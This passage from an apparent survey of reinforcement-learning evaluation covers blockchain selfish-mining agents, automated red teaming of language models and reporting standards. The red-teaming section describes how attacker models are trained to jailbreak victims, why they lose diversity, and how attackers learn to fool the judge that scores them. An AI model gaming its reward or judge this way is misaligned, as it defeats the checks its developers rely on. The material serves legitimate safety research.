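Calculating the best strategy exactly avoids this doubt, and is possible if the problem is small enough. Keller (2025) did this in *Automated Selfish Mining Analysis for DAG-Based PoW Consensus Protocols* for five protocols with at most six blocks in play. The parallel protocol with constant pay was the most resistant in every setting, although in the 2023 results it had done worse than Bitcoin when few miners followed the attacker.

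The two results don't necessarily conflict. The exact study used four puzzle solutions per block instead of eight, and did not include the case where only 5% of miners follow the attacker. The limit of six also restricts attackers more in this parallel protocol than in Bitcoin. It allows six complete steps of the chain in Bitcoin but only one and a half in the parallel protocol, where each step takes four solutions and every solution counts towards the limit. Keller warns that the limit may have skewed the results.

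The same study compared Ethereum before and after an update called Byzantium. In Keller's model of the original version, side blocks earned full pay but did not count when the difficulty was adjusted. Ten blocks in the chain and two beside it would earn 12 rewards for 10 units of progress, so creating side blocks raised total pay. Byzantium reduced the pay for side blocks and counted them as progress. The update made selfish mining much less profitable, but it also changed how miners choose between chains, so the payment change may not explain the whole drop.

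Bitcoin's rewards change even without an update. The fixed reward per block halves about every four years, and user fees, which vary from block to block, make up a growing part of miners' income. An occasional block with very high fees gives miners an extra reason to break the rules. Li and colleagues report that Bar-Zur and colleagues used reinforcement learning in 2022 to estimate the effect. The estimated share of computing power needed for a profitable attack fell to 20% after three halvings, 17% after four and 12% after five.

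The timing of rewards affects how easily an agent can learn an attack. Hou and colleagues considered blockchains well suited to reinforcement learning because miners are paid continually, whereas a chess or Go player learns the result only at the end. But rewards can arrive late in the system that *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) trains agents to manipulate, where participants deposit coins instead of solving puzzles. An action there may affect only who gets to add blocks in the next round, so the agent has few signals to learn from.

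## Do attackers of language models lose variety when only success is rewarded?

The payment from a blockchain attack shows whether it worked, but an attack on a language model produces only text, so something has to decide whether that text counts as a failure by the model. In automated red teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes test inputs, a second (the victim) answers them, and a third (the judge) scores the answers. The judge's score is the attacker's reward. Developers use successful attacks to find weaknesses and to train the victim to refuse such requests, so many versions of the same attack are little more useful than one.

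Attackers rewarded only for success usually lose variety. How much they lose depends on the rest of the training and on whether researchers compare attacks with the same goal or with many different goals.

### Why repetition pays

Let π(y) be the probability that the attacker writes the input y, and R(y) the average score of the victim's answers to it. Training on success alone maximises

Σ_y π(y) R(y).

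When only success is rewarded, an attacker's expected reward is the average of its inputs' success rates, weighted by how often it writes each one. This average is highest when the attacker always writes the best input. Suppose three inputs succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. An attacker that always writes the first succeeds 90% of the time, while one that writes each equally often succeeds about 83% of the time. If all three worked equally well, repeating one would earn the same reward as varying them. Training could still narrow the attacks, because each success makes the attacker more likely to write the same input again.

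Researchers often add a penalty for departing from the starting model, π₀. If the penalty is the KL divergence from π₀ multiplied by a weight β, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose there are only two inputs, which the starting model writes equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The best policy writes the better input 73% of the time with β = 0.3, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.03. A weak penalty therefore preserves little variety when one input works better than the rest. Among inputs that work equally well, the best policy keeps the starting model's proportions.

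When an attacker is rewarded for novelty, the reward for an attack depends on what the attacker has already written. A new attack can then earn more reward than an old one that succeeds more often, as with the dissimilarity reward in the driving tests.

### Early experiments

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of training, with a toxicity classifier as the judge. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) added a reward for inputs that differed from others in the same batch, then removed it to test its effect.

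In the first experiment, the attacker tried to make a model produce toxic text. With the diversity reward, the judge classified 31% of the victim's outputs as toxic. Without it, the attacker wrote repetitive inputs that never succeeded. In the second experiment, the attacker tried to make the model produce false statements. Without the diversity reward, it wrote exactly the same input 61 times out of 100.

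The argument about weighted averages does not explain the first result, because the attacker was not repeating something that worked. It had probably settled on a few inputs before finding any that succeeded. A diversity reward can therefore help an attacker find its first successes and vary them later.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared several rewards with the same starting model and victim. One was the curiosity reward of Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), which penalises attacks that resemble earlier ones. The paper's own methods gave the attacker a specific goal for each attack and rewarded it for meeting that goal. In two versions, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and was also rewarded for making each attempt different from the previous ones.

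In the table, diversity is the average distance between attacks, which is 0 if they are all identical. Style diversity leaves out differences that come from the goals. The figures for trained attackers are averages over three training runs.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
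| Goal-specific rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus a reward for any difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, plus a reward for a different style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

With the success reward alone, the attacks lost over 90% of their diversity. The judge for that reward checked only whether an answer broke a general content policy, so one attack could earn the reward whatever the goal was. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether the victim had done what the goal specified, the attacker trained on that reward had a 0% success rate. Their own attackers also often ignored the goal, with success rates of 15% for the single-attempt version and 3% for the others.

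The comparison strongly suggests that the reward affects variety, since every trained attacker with additional rewards was more diverse than the one without them. It is weaker evidence about which additional reward is best, because the uncertainty ranges of the last two rows overlap on both measures of diversity and the curiosity attacker's success varied greatly between runs.

### Three runs with a success-only reward

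In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternately trained an attacker and a victim using GRPO. The attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, even though its reward also depended on the quality of its inputs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods of keeping the attacker's choice of words more random. One raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered success from 84% to 73%. The other changed neither figure. When they read the attacks, they found that the extra randomness mostly changed the wording, not the strategy. The comparison did not include an untrained attacker, so it does not show how much variety the training had removed.

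Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the narrowing with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The victim again learned to refuse successful attacks as training went on. At regular points, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours from a public test set. A text encoder turned each attack into a vector, and Tava calculated the average distance between attacks aimed at the same behaviour. The measure of diversity is

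average distance after training / average distance before training.

If the average distance falls from 0.20 to 0.12, for example, the attacker has kept 0.6 of its diversity. Before the experiment, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if this fraction and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 and the attacks remained effective. The table shows the three planned checks for each run. Success is the share of behaviours for which the first attack worked against the original victim.

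| Run | Diversity after 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 12 rounds | Success before training | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at the last check. Run 1 had narrowly missed it after eight rounds, when its interval reached 0.754.

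In runs 1 and 2, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling, while in run 3 it started to fall almost at once. The rise may have occurred because only about 4% of attacks succeeded early in training, which left the attacker few successes to concentrate on. Measuring diversity only early in runs 1 and 2 would have suggested that a success-only reward increases it.

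Part of the later fall comes from the attacks getting longer, since this encoder tends to place longer texts closer together. By the end of training, the average attack in the three runs was 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times as long as before. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three intervals were still below 1, but none was entirely below 0.75. The attacks did become more alike, though perhaps somewhat less than the main figures suggest.

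The stopping point is another reason for caution. Tava ended training after seeing that diversity was below the threshold in all three runs, and partly because of cost. Diversity could have risen again, as it did earlier in run 1, from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Tava drew new attacks for the final check after deciding to stop, but they came from the same trained attackers, so the problem remains.

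The experiment also included no other reward for comparison. The victim kept changing, the attacker had a small penalty for departing from its starting model, and Tava used several techniques to keep training stable. Diversity fell, but any of these may have affected it, so the runs don't show that the success-only reward caused the fall. Beutel and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about the cause, although their success-only reward did not depend on the goal.

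Tava's measure counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. The share of behaviours for which at least one of the eight attacks worked rose from 15–23% before training to 100% by the end. A tester would have had successful attacks on far more behaviours after training, even though the attacks on each behaviour had become more alike.

### Can success and variety rise together?

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues saw much less narrowing in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). Their reward depended only on success, apart from a penalty for badly formatted outputs. Training raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training. The untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, the more successful ones tended to produce more diverse attacks.

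This result is compatible with Tava's because the two studies measured diversity differently. Padmakumar and colleagues gave the attacker thousands of different instructions, each with a specific task and a suggested approach, and compared successful attacks across instructions. An attacker that always gave the same response to the same instruction could still score well on this measure, but it would have scored 0 on Tava's, which compared eight responses to one instruction. More successful attackers may also have followed their varied instructions more closely, which would raise diversity along with success.

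Padmakumar and colleagues also tried a reward for writing attacks unlike those of the untrained model. In one set-up, the attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. They succeeded more often on new kinds of goal but slightly less often on familiar ones. In another, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The researchers could not explain the collapse but thought that more tuning might prevent it. They trained each attacker only once, so differences between random seeds could account for some of these results, including the link between success and diversity.

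### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Another approach changes the aim of training. Instead of maximising the average score, the attacker learns to write each input with a probability proportional to its score:

π(y) = R(y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the scores of all possible inputs. The three inputs with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 would then have probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%, if there were no others. Variety is part of the goal here, so no separate bonus is necessary.

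Z is hard to estimate because the number of possible inputs is enormous, and bad estimates make training unstable. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating Z by comparing inputs in pairs. If one input has a score of 0.9 and the other 0.3, the first should be three times as likely, whatever Z is. The method also leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores, because the difference may be noise.

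Each method wrote 1,024 attacks, and variety was measured by counting the successful ones that were clearly different from one another. The results are averages of three trials.

| Method | Different successful attacks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 92% |
| PPO with curiosity reward | 4 | 37% |
| Earlier proportional method | 18 | 94% |
| New proportional method | 134 | 93% |

PPO succeeded more than 900 times with only three different attacks. The new method was about as successful and found 45 times as many different attacks. Kwon and colleagues ran all four methods themselves, so uneven tuning may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that tuning is unlikely to explain most of it.

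Much of the improvement over the earlier method has little to do with comparing pairs. The judge scored some meaningless text at 0.2 to 0.3. Meaningless strings far outnumber meaningful ones, so even an attacker that produced text exactly in proportion to its score would write mostly gibberish. Without a safeguard against gibberish, neither method found any successful attacks.

The earlier method kept inputs close to ordinary text by multiplying the score by the input's probability under a reference model, which also favours the most predictable inputs. In a separate test, replacing this with a check on only the least likely words raised the method's count from 14 to 67. Comparing pairs then raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. Subtracting each batch's average, a simpler way to avoid estimating Z, gave 106, about the same as comparing pairs, so pairs helped mainly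 because the noisy, near-equal ones could be ignored.

### Different measures, different rankings

Kwon and colleagues measured diversity in several other ways. The next table includes a model that they prompted to write attacks without further training, and Jailbreak-R1, a published attacker that they did not retrain for this victim. Average distance comes from three trials, and the other columns come from one sample of 1,024 attacks.

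| Method | Successful attacks | Average distance | Groups by similarity | Groups by density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 29 | 0.72 | 23 | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 0.80 | 78 | 8 |
| Earlier proportional method | 962 | 0.33 | 15 | 18 |
| New proportional method | 976 | 0.48 | 107 | 81 |

Jailbreak-R1 is the most diverse by average distance, and the new method comes third. The new method clearly has the most groups, whether attacks are grouped by similarity or by density. The earlier proportional method has fewer groups than simple prompting by similarity, but more by density.

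These differences follow from the definitions. An average does not depend on how many attacks succeeded, whereas a count usually grows with that number. Grouping by density requires several similar attacks to form a group, so it leaves out successes that resemble no others. Nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's successful attacks differed from the rest, which makes it useful to a tester who can run many failed attempts. The new method is better for a tester who can run only a few.

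Distances between text vectors can also fail to measure the variety a tester cares about. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. They also noticed that attacks trained with the curiosity reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though their score seemed high.

In Tava's experiment, runs 1 and 3 ended with the same diversity of 0.63 but very different mixes of strategies. An automatic classification put 79% of the successful attacks from the last update of run 1 into one family of strategies. In run 3, no family had more than 32%. But the classification used the same encoder as the diversity measure, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

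A more practical test is to train a victim on one attacker's output and then try another attacker on it. After Kwon and colleagues trained the victim to refuse the earlier proportional method's attacks, the new method still succeeded 22.5% of the time. When they trained the victim on the new method's attacks instead, the earlier method succeeded only 0.03% of the time. The new method therefore covered almost everything the earlier one could do, but not the other way round. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow attacks left a similar gap in their victim. After training against their attackers, the victim still failed on 24–26% of a public collection of attacks, but on only about 2% of another test set.

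### When the attacker fools the judge

All of these success rates depend on a judge that can be wrong. Here, an attacker hacks the reward by drawing out harmless answers that the judge wrongly labels as harmful. If the attacker also loses variety, nearly all its attacks may exploit the same mistake.

Casper and colleagues trained a judge on an existing set of true and false claims, and the attacker learned to exploit it. The judge classified 95% of the victim's answers to the attacker as false, but the answers had no apparent tendency to be untrue, and many were not factual claims at all. The researchers then trained another judge on 20,000 of the victim's own statements, which people had labelled as true, false or neither. With this judge, the attacker drew out statements on topics that often attract misinformation. When they used a chatbot's labels instead of human ones, the judge was again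 easy to exploit.

Padmakumar and colleagues had more trouble with reward hacking when they trained an attacker on a single goal with a simple program as the judge. They found no significant examples of it when they trained on many goals with a language model as the judge. Because they changed both the number of goals and the judge, it is unclear which change helped.

Using a different judge after training can reveal some of these problems. Kwon and colleagues rescored their attacks with a second safety classifier. The new method's success rate hardly changed, at 94%, while the number of different successful attacks fell from 134 to 107. These results make it unlikely that most of the attacks only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, although two classifiers can share the same mistakes. Tava used the same classifier to give rewards and to measure success, without human checks, so some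 of the rise in success may reflect what that classifier tends to accept.

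## What should a report of a reinforcement-learning experiment contain?

Seeds, hyperparameters, code, rewards and training length can each change which method looks best, so a reader needs to know about all of them to judge a result. Researchers already have most of this information and can publish it with little effort. Extra training runs and proper tuning of rival methods take much more time and computing power.

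| What to report | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Every run's score, with an interval around any average | Almost nothing once the runs exist |
| Enough runs to support the claim | One full training per run |
| The spread of scores over many test episodes of each trained agent | Some simulation, but no training |
| The settings tried for each method, with equal tuning for all | About as much tuning for each rival as for the new method |
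| Final scores on seeds that played no part in tuning | Extra runs, but only with the chosen settings |
| The full reward function and the versions rejected | A page of text, and a log kept during development |
| A task score that does not depend on the reward | One more measurement per test episode |
| Learning curves and the reason for the training length | Little, unless the claim calls for longer training |

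### Runs and test episodes

A claim about an algorithm is a claim about the agents it would produce with new seeds, so the number of training runs matters more than the number of test episodes. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. Even a single agent's scores could vary widely. PPO's scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, although the average and its standard error were 209.3 ± 3.2. A2C's scores on Q*bert had two peaks, and the average fell between them, at a score the agents rarely got.

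Pooling games from several agents can make the average score look more certain than it is. Suppose ten agents play 100 games each, their true averages differ with a standard deviation of 20, and each agent's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 100. Treating the 1,000 games as independent gives a standard error of √((20² + 100²)/1000) = 3.2. The correct figure is √(20²/10 + 100²/1000) = 7.1, because there are only ten agents. With unlimited test games it would still be 6.3, since only training more agents reduces the first term.

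Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of test scores. This takes little extra compute because it needs no further training. The distribution is most useful to someone who will deploy one particular agent.

The number of runs needed depends on the task. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting on six small tasks and took the resulting ranking as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer runs. The table shows how often those papers got the ranking wrong.

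| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWorld | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| MountainCar | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| PuddleWorld | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| LunarLander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One swapped pair among the four algorithms counts as an error here, so a comparison of only two would go wrong less often.

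Small samples mislead partly because they can miss rare failures. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld did very badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of these failures. When that happens, the average is too high and the interval around it is too narrow. About 20 runs gave reliable intervals in this case. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for a strong claim in almost all cases.

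*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents with safety limits, also reports that using few seeds can understate uncertainty. On two of its eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the experiment has measured the average, and it shrinks as runs are added. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of runs, and it does not shrink to zero with more runs. A reader who can train only one agent needs the tolerance interval.

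### Summarising several tasks

Most benchmarks combine scores from many tasks into one number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined the Atari benchmark that allows 100,000 actions per game, which Obando-Ceron and colleagues later used. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The team ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller groups from those runs to see how much the usual summary, the median score across games, would vary.

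The median score varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. It was also biased when there were few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival.

Some published conclusions did not hold up under reanalysis. DER, the retuned version of Rainbow, had looked worse than another algorithm, OTR, but may be better. CURL had appeared to beat DER, but its score used the best result from several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL. On another benchmark, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating a rival that the method's designers claimed to have improved on.

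Experimenters should decide in advance when to evaluate an agent, and the report should state when the evaluation took place, because the choice can affect the result even within one run. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a typical DQN agent's score had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over its last 20 evaluations, depending on the version and the task.

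Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean. This pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose two runs on each of four games give these scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level:

0, 0.1, **0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8**, 0.9, 7.6

The mean is 1.3, although seven of the eight scores are below 1. The interquartile mean, which averages the four scores in bold, is 0.45. The median is similar, at 0.4, but it depends on only two scores, so it varies more by chance.

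But the interquartile mean leaves out failures if they make up less than a quarter of the runs. If 16 of 20 runs on one task score 0.9 and four score 0, the interquartile mean is 0.9, while the ordinary mean is 0.72. Patterson and colleagues saw occasional disastrous DQN runs on nearly every task they tried, and they warn against choosing the interquartile mean just to do fewer runs. They find it most useful across a collection of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible tasks would otherwise distort the result.

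A performance profile keeps the failures visible. For each threshold τ, it gives

F(τ) = (number of runs that score above τ) / (total number of runs).

In the example with eight scores, F is 62.5% at 0.25, 37.5% at 0.5 and 12.5% at 1. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, that algorithm is better by any reasonable summary. The curves often cross, and then the ranking depends on which scores matter to the user.

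Any such summary also needs a confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which draws thousands of new sets of runs at random from the existing ones, separately for each task and with repeats allowed. It recalculates the summary for each set and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

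Running both methods with the same seeds can make a comparison more precise without extra training runs. Suppose method A scores 10, 20 and 30 with three seeds, and method B scores 8, 17 and 27 with the same seeds. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but A scores 2 or 3 points higher with every seed. This works only if the shared seeds give both methods the same difficulties, such as the same starting positions. Making many comparisons in one paper also requires a stricter significance threshold, because each comparison could look significant by chance.

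### Tuning

Each setting that a team tries is another chance to get a lucky score. Suppose all settings are equally good, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the team runs each setting five times. On average, the highest-scoring of six settings will look 5.7 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 100 will look 11 points better. A team that tries 100 settings for its own method and six for a rival therefore gives its own method an average advantage of more than 5 points, even though the two methods are equally good.

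Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for every method. If a method with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, a method with two could be tested at the six combinations of three values of one and two of the other. The report should also list the values tried. If the best value was the highest or lowest tried, a better one may lie outside the range.

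Rerunning the chosen setting on new seeds removes the luck from its score, which Eimer and colleagues found could be large. But the setting may still be inferior, in which case the new runs only measure it more precisely. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an automated research program that reruns its best result with new seeds and reports the new average. The program accepts an improvement only if the new average is at least two standard deviations better than the baseline and every valid rerun meets the safety limit. Such checks matter more when software can try far more settings than a person would.

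Patterson and colleagues show what can go wrong by repeating a well-known comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah. The original paper used five runs and found that SAC did better. With 30 runs and the procedure described in that paper, SAC scored lower than reported. The public code contained examples that began with 10,000 random actions, which the paper had not mentioned, and adding this phase brought SAC's average close to the published one. With better settings for DDPG and no random phase for either method, DDPG did about as well as SAC and probably better. One task does not overturn SAC's general reputation, but the original comparison had depended on an unreported detail and a poorly tuned DDPG baseline.

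Tuning all algorithms equally takes a lot of computation if every task needs its own search. To reduce this, the cross-environment study proposes choosing one setting for all tasks from a few runs on each, then testing only that setting with perhaps 100 runs. This also changes what the experiment measures, because algorithms that need separate tuning for each task do worse. One neural-network agent looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with a shared setting it did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks.

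### The reward

A reward definition is complete if a reader could calculate the reward for any step by hand. It should give every term and its weight, and state when in the step the program calculates the reward. It should also give the rules that end an episode and describe any clipping, scaling or normalisation in the order the program applies them. If a classifier or language model supplies the reward, the definition should include the model's version, its instructions and the score that counts as a success. Publishing the code helps readers catch omissions in the text, such as the undocumented deduction in CAGE 4.

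A report should include the rejected versions of the reward, because choosing among rewards is a form of tuning. The experts Booth and colleagues observed tried about four versions each. With five runs per reward and the same spread as above, the best of four equally good rewards would look 4.6 points better than it is. The choice may also favour the algorithm that the team used while writing the reward. A short list of the rewards the team tried, the algorithm used with each, and the reasons for the changes would let readers judge both problems.

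Existing checklists do not directly require a description of the reward. The checklist included in *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, gives data splits, hyperparameters and the optimiser as examples of necessary details, but not the reward. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a general guide for computer science, calls for the tuning procedure, the seeds and the code.

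A report should also compare agents trained on different rewards by a common task score, such as the number of compromised computers in network defence. If users might reasonably disagree about how to weigh the parts of this score, the report should give each part separately.

Even the discount factor can distort a score. When a discount is used only to help an agent learn, Patterson and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter and recommend scoring the agent without it. Suppose the task is to reach a goal quickly, with a reward of −1 per step. Agent A always takes 100 steps, while agent B takes 10 steps half the time and 300 the other half. Their average step counts are 100 and 155, so A is faster on average. But with γ = 0.99, their average discounted returns are −63 and −52, which makes B look better, because discounting gives little weight to the later steps of a very long episode.

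### The amount of training

A ranking of algorithms may hold only for the amount of data used in the experiment. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained older algorithms on the Atari benchmark that allows 100,000 actions per game. Researchers had mostly compared new methods on this benchmark with descendants of Rainbow, assuming that the algorithm that does best with 200 million frames will also do best with little data.

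The last three algorithms in the table predict the whole distribution of possible returns, an approach that did best with 200 million frames. The table's first algorithm, a simpler design from 2016, separates the value of a state from the advantage of each action. Scores are again scaled so that random play is 0 and human level is 1.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
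| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

The dueling network's median score is far above those of algorithms that beat it when data are plentiful, but its mean score is slightly below C51's, so the ranking also depends on whether the report uses the median or the mean. One newer method, DrQ, extends the dueling network, but its original paper reported an 82% gain over DER instead. Korkmaz calculates that DrQ's gain over the dueling network is only 11%.

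The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Korkmaz gave the older algorithms the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which may suit the dueling network better than the others. A fairer test would tune each algorithm for the small amount of data, since retuning Rainbow this way had already reversed an earlier result.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect reversals. Korkmaz considers agents that estimate values as a weighted sum of d features, and measures their regret, the total return they lose during training compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee after K episodes is about

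d√K + √d · I · K,

where I measures how poorly the features can represent the true values. More features take longer to learn but leave a smaller permanent error. For example, take a small model with d = 25 and I = 0.02 and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 3,500 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million, it gives 125,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now better. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the same trade-off is plausible for them.

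A paper should show the whole learning curve and limit its claims to the training lengths it tested. It should also compare a new method with the algorithm it extends, regardless of how that algorithm ranks on other benchmarks.

### Language models

Tests of language models add another source of chance, because a model's words are usually chosen partly at random and its answer to the same question can vary. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under common conditions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over ten evaluations for a small DeepSeek model and four versions that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning.

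| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

None of the strong gains reported for Open-RS was statistically significant in the retest, but DeepScaleR clearly improved. Reinforcement learning also produced large gains in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. One such model's score on MATH-500 rose from 64.3% to 79.4%.

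Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times and using the same software and hardware for all models. One model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. A larger test also helps. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

Repeated evaluation does not replace repeated training. Each model in the table comes from one training run, so the retest shows that this copy of DeepScaleR is better than its starting model, but not how often the same training would succeed.

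The number of training runs needed depends on how much they differ. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two methods, each method needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With σ = 5 points, that means 16 runs for a difference of 5 points and 100 for a difference of 2.

Recent estimates of σ differ widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting, and the standard deviation of success rates was at most about half a point with 32 billion parameters and up to 1 point with 7 billion. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by up to 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the study tested. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3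 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Those runs probably used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but they show that a large model does not guarantee a small spread, so a team has to measure the spread for its own training.

### When repeated runs cost too much

The main objection to these rules is the computing and money they require. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and training large language models can require much more computing. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a study of language-model training, did not repeat any configuration with another seed, citing its limited computing and financial budget.

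A single successful run is enough to prove that a task is possible, but it does not show that one method is generally better than another. Patterson and colleagues compare researchers who can manage only one run to a laboratory that can afford only one rat. Such a laboratory has to choose a different question, and they advise reinforcement-learning researchers to do the same, for example by using a smaller environment.

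A smaller environment makes the result more certain but perhaps less relevant, since rankings can change with the amount of data and probably with model size. A sensible compromise is to repeat the comparison many times at a small scale, then run it once or twice at full scale to check that the result still holds. The paper can then claim a reliable difference only at the small scale.

Faster simulators also make it practical to run more seeds and test more hyperparameter settings. *CRAX* trained every baseline with 20 seeds on all eight tasks and also varied the hyperparameters. On one task, changing PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a rival method. Running 20 seeds with only the original setting would have given a precise but misleading ranking.

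Practice in 2026 varies widely. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* used the same 50 seeds across methods and reported bootstrap intervals. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten seeds and reported 99% intervals, but its normal approximation makes them about a fifth narrower than the standard formula for ten runs would. *Beyond Entropy* (2026), on language models, averaged results over five seeds, with standard deviations to be added later. These examples cannot show how common each practice is.

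*CIG* reports the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, and calls this the field's accepted way to obtain statistically significant results. It uses five seeds, fewer than the ten at which Agarwal and colleagues found these intervals reliable.

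## What does a learned attack, or a failed search, show about the system tested?

If an attacker beats a victim and other researchers can repeat the result, the victim has a weakness under the conditions of the test. If the attacker loses, the victim may be robust or the attacker may be weak, and the score alone does not show which. Similarly, Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, paraphrases the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to say that automated software tests can show that vulnerabilities exist, but not that there are none.

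In games, a victim's exploitability is how much worse it does against the best possible opponent than a perfect player would. A trained attacker can do no better than that opponent, so its result is only a lower bound on exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports such bounds for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Attackers trained with DQN won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly, but only about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions were probably harder to exploit, but they may also have had weaknesses that DQN was worse at finding.

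### What a successful attack establishes

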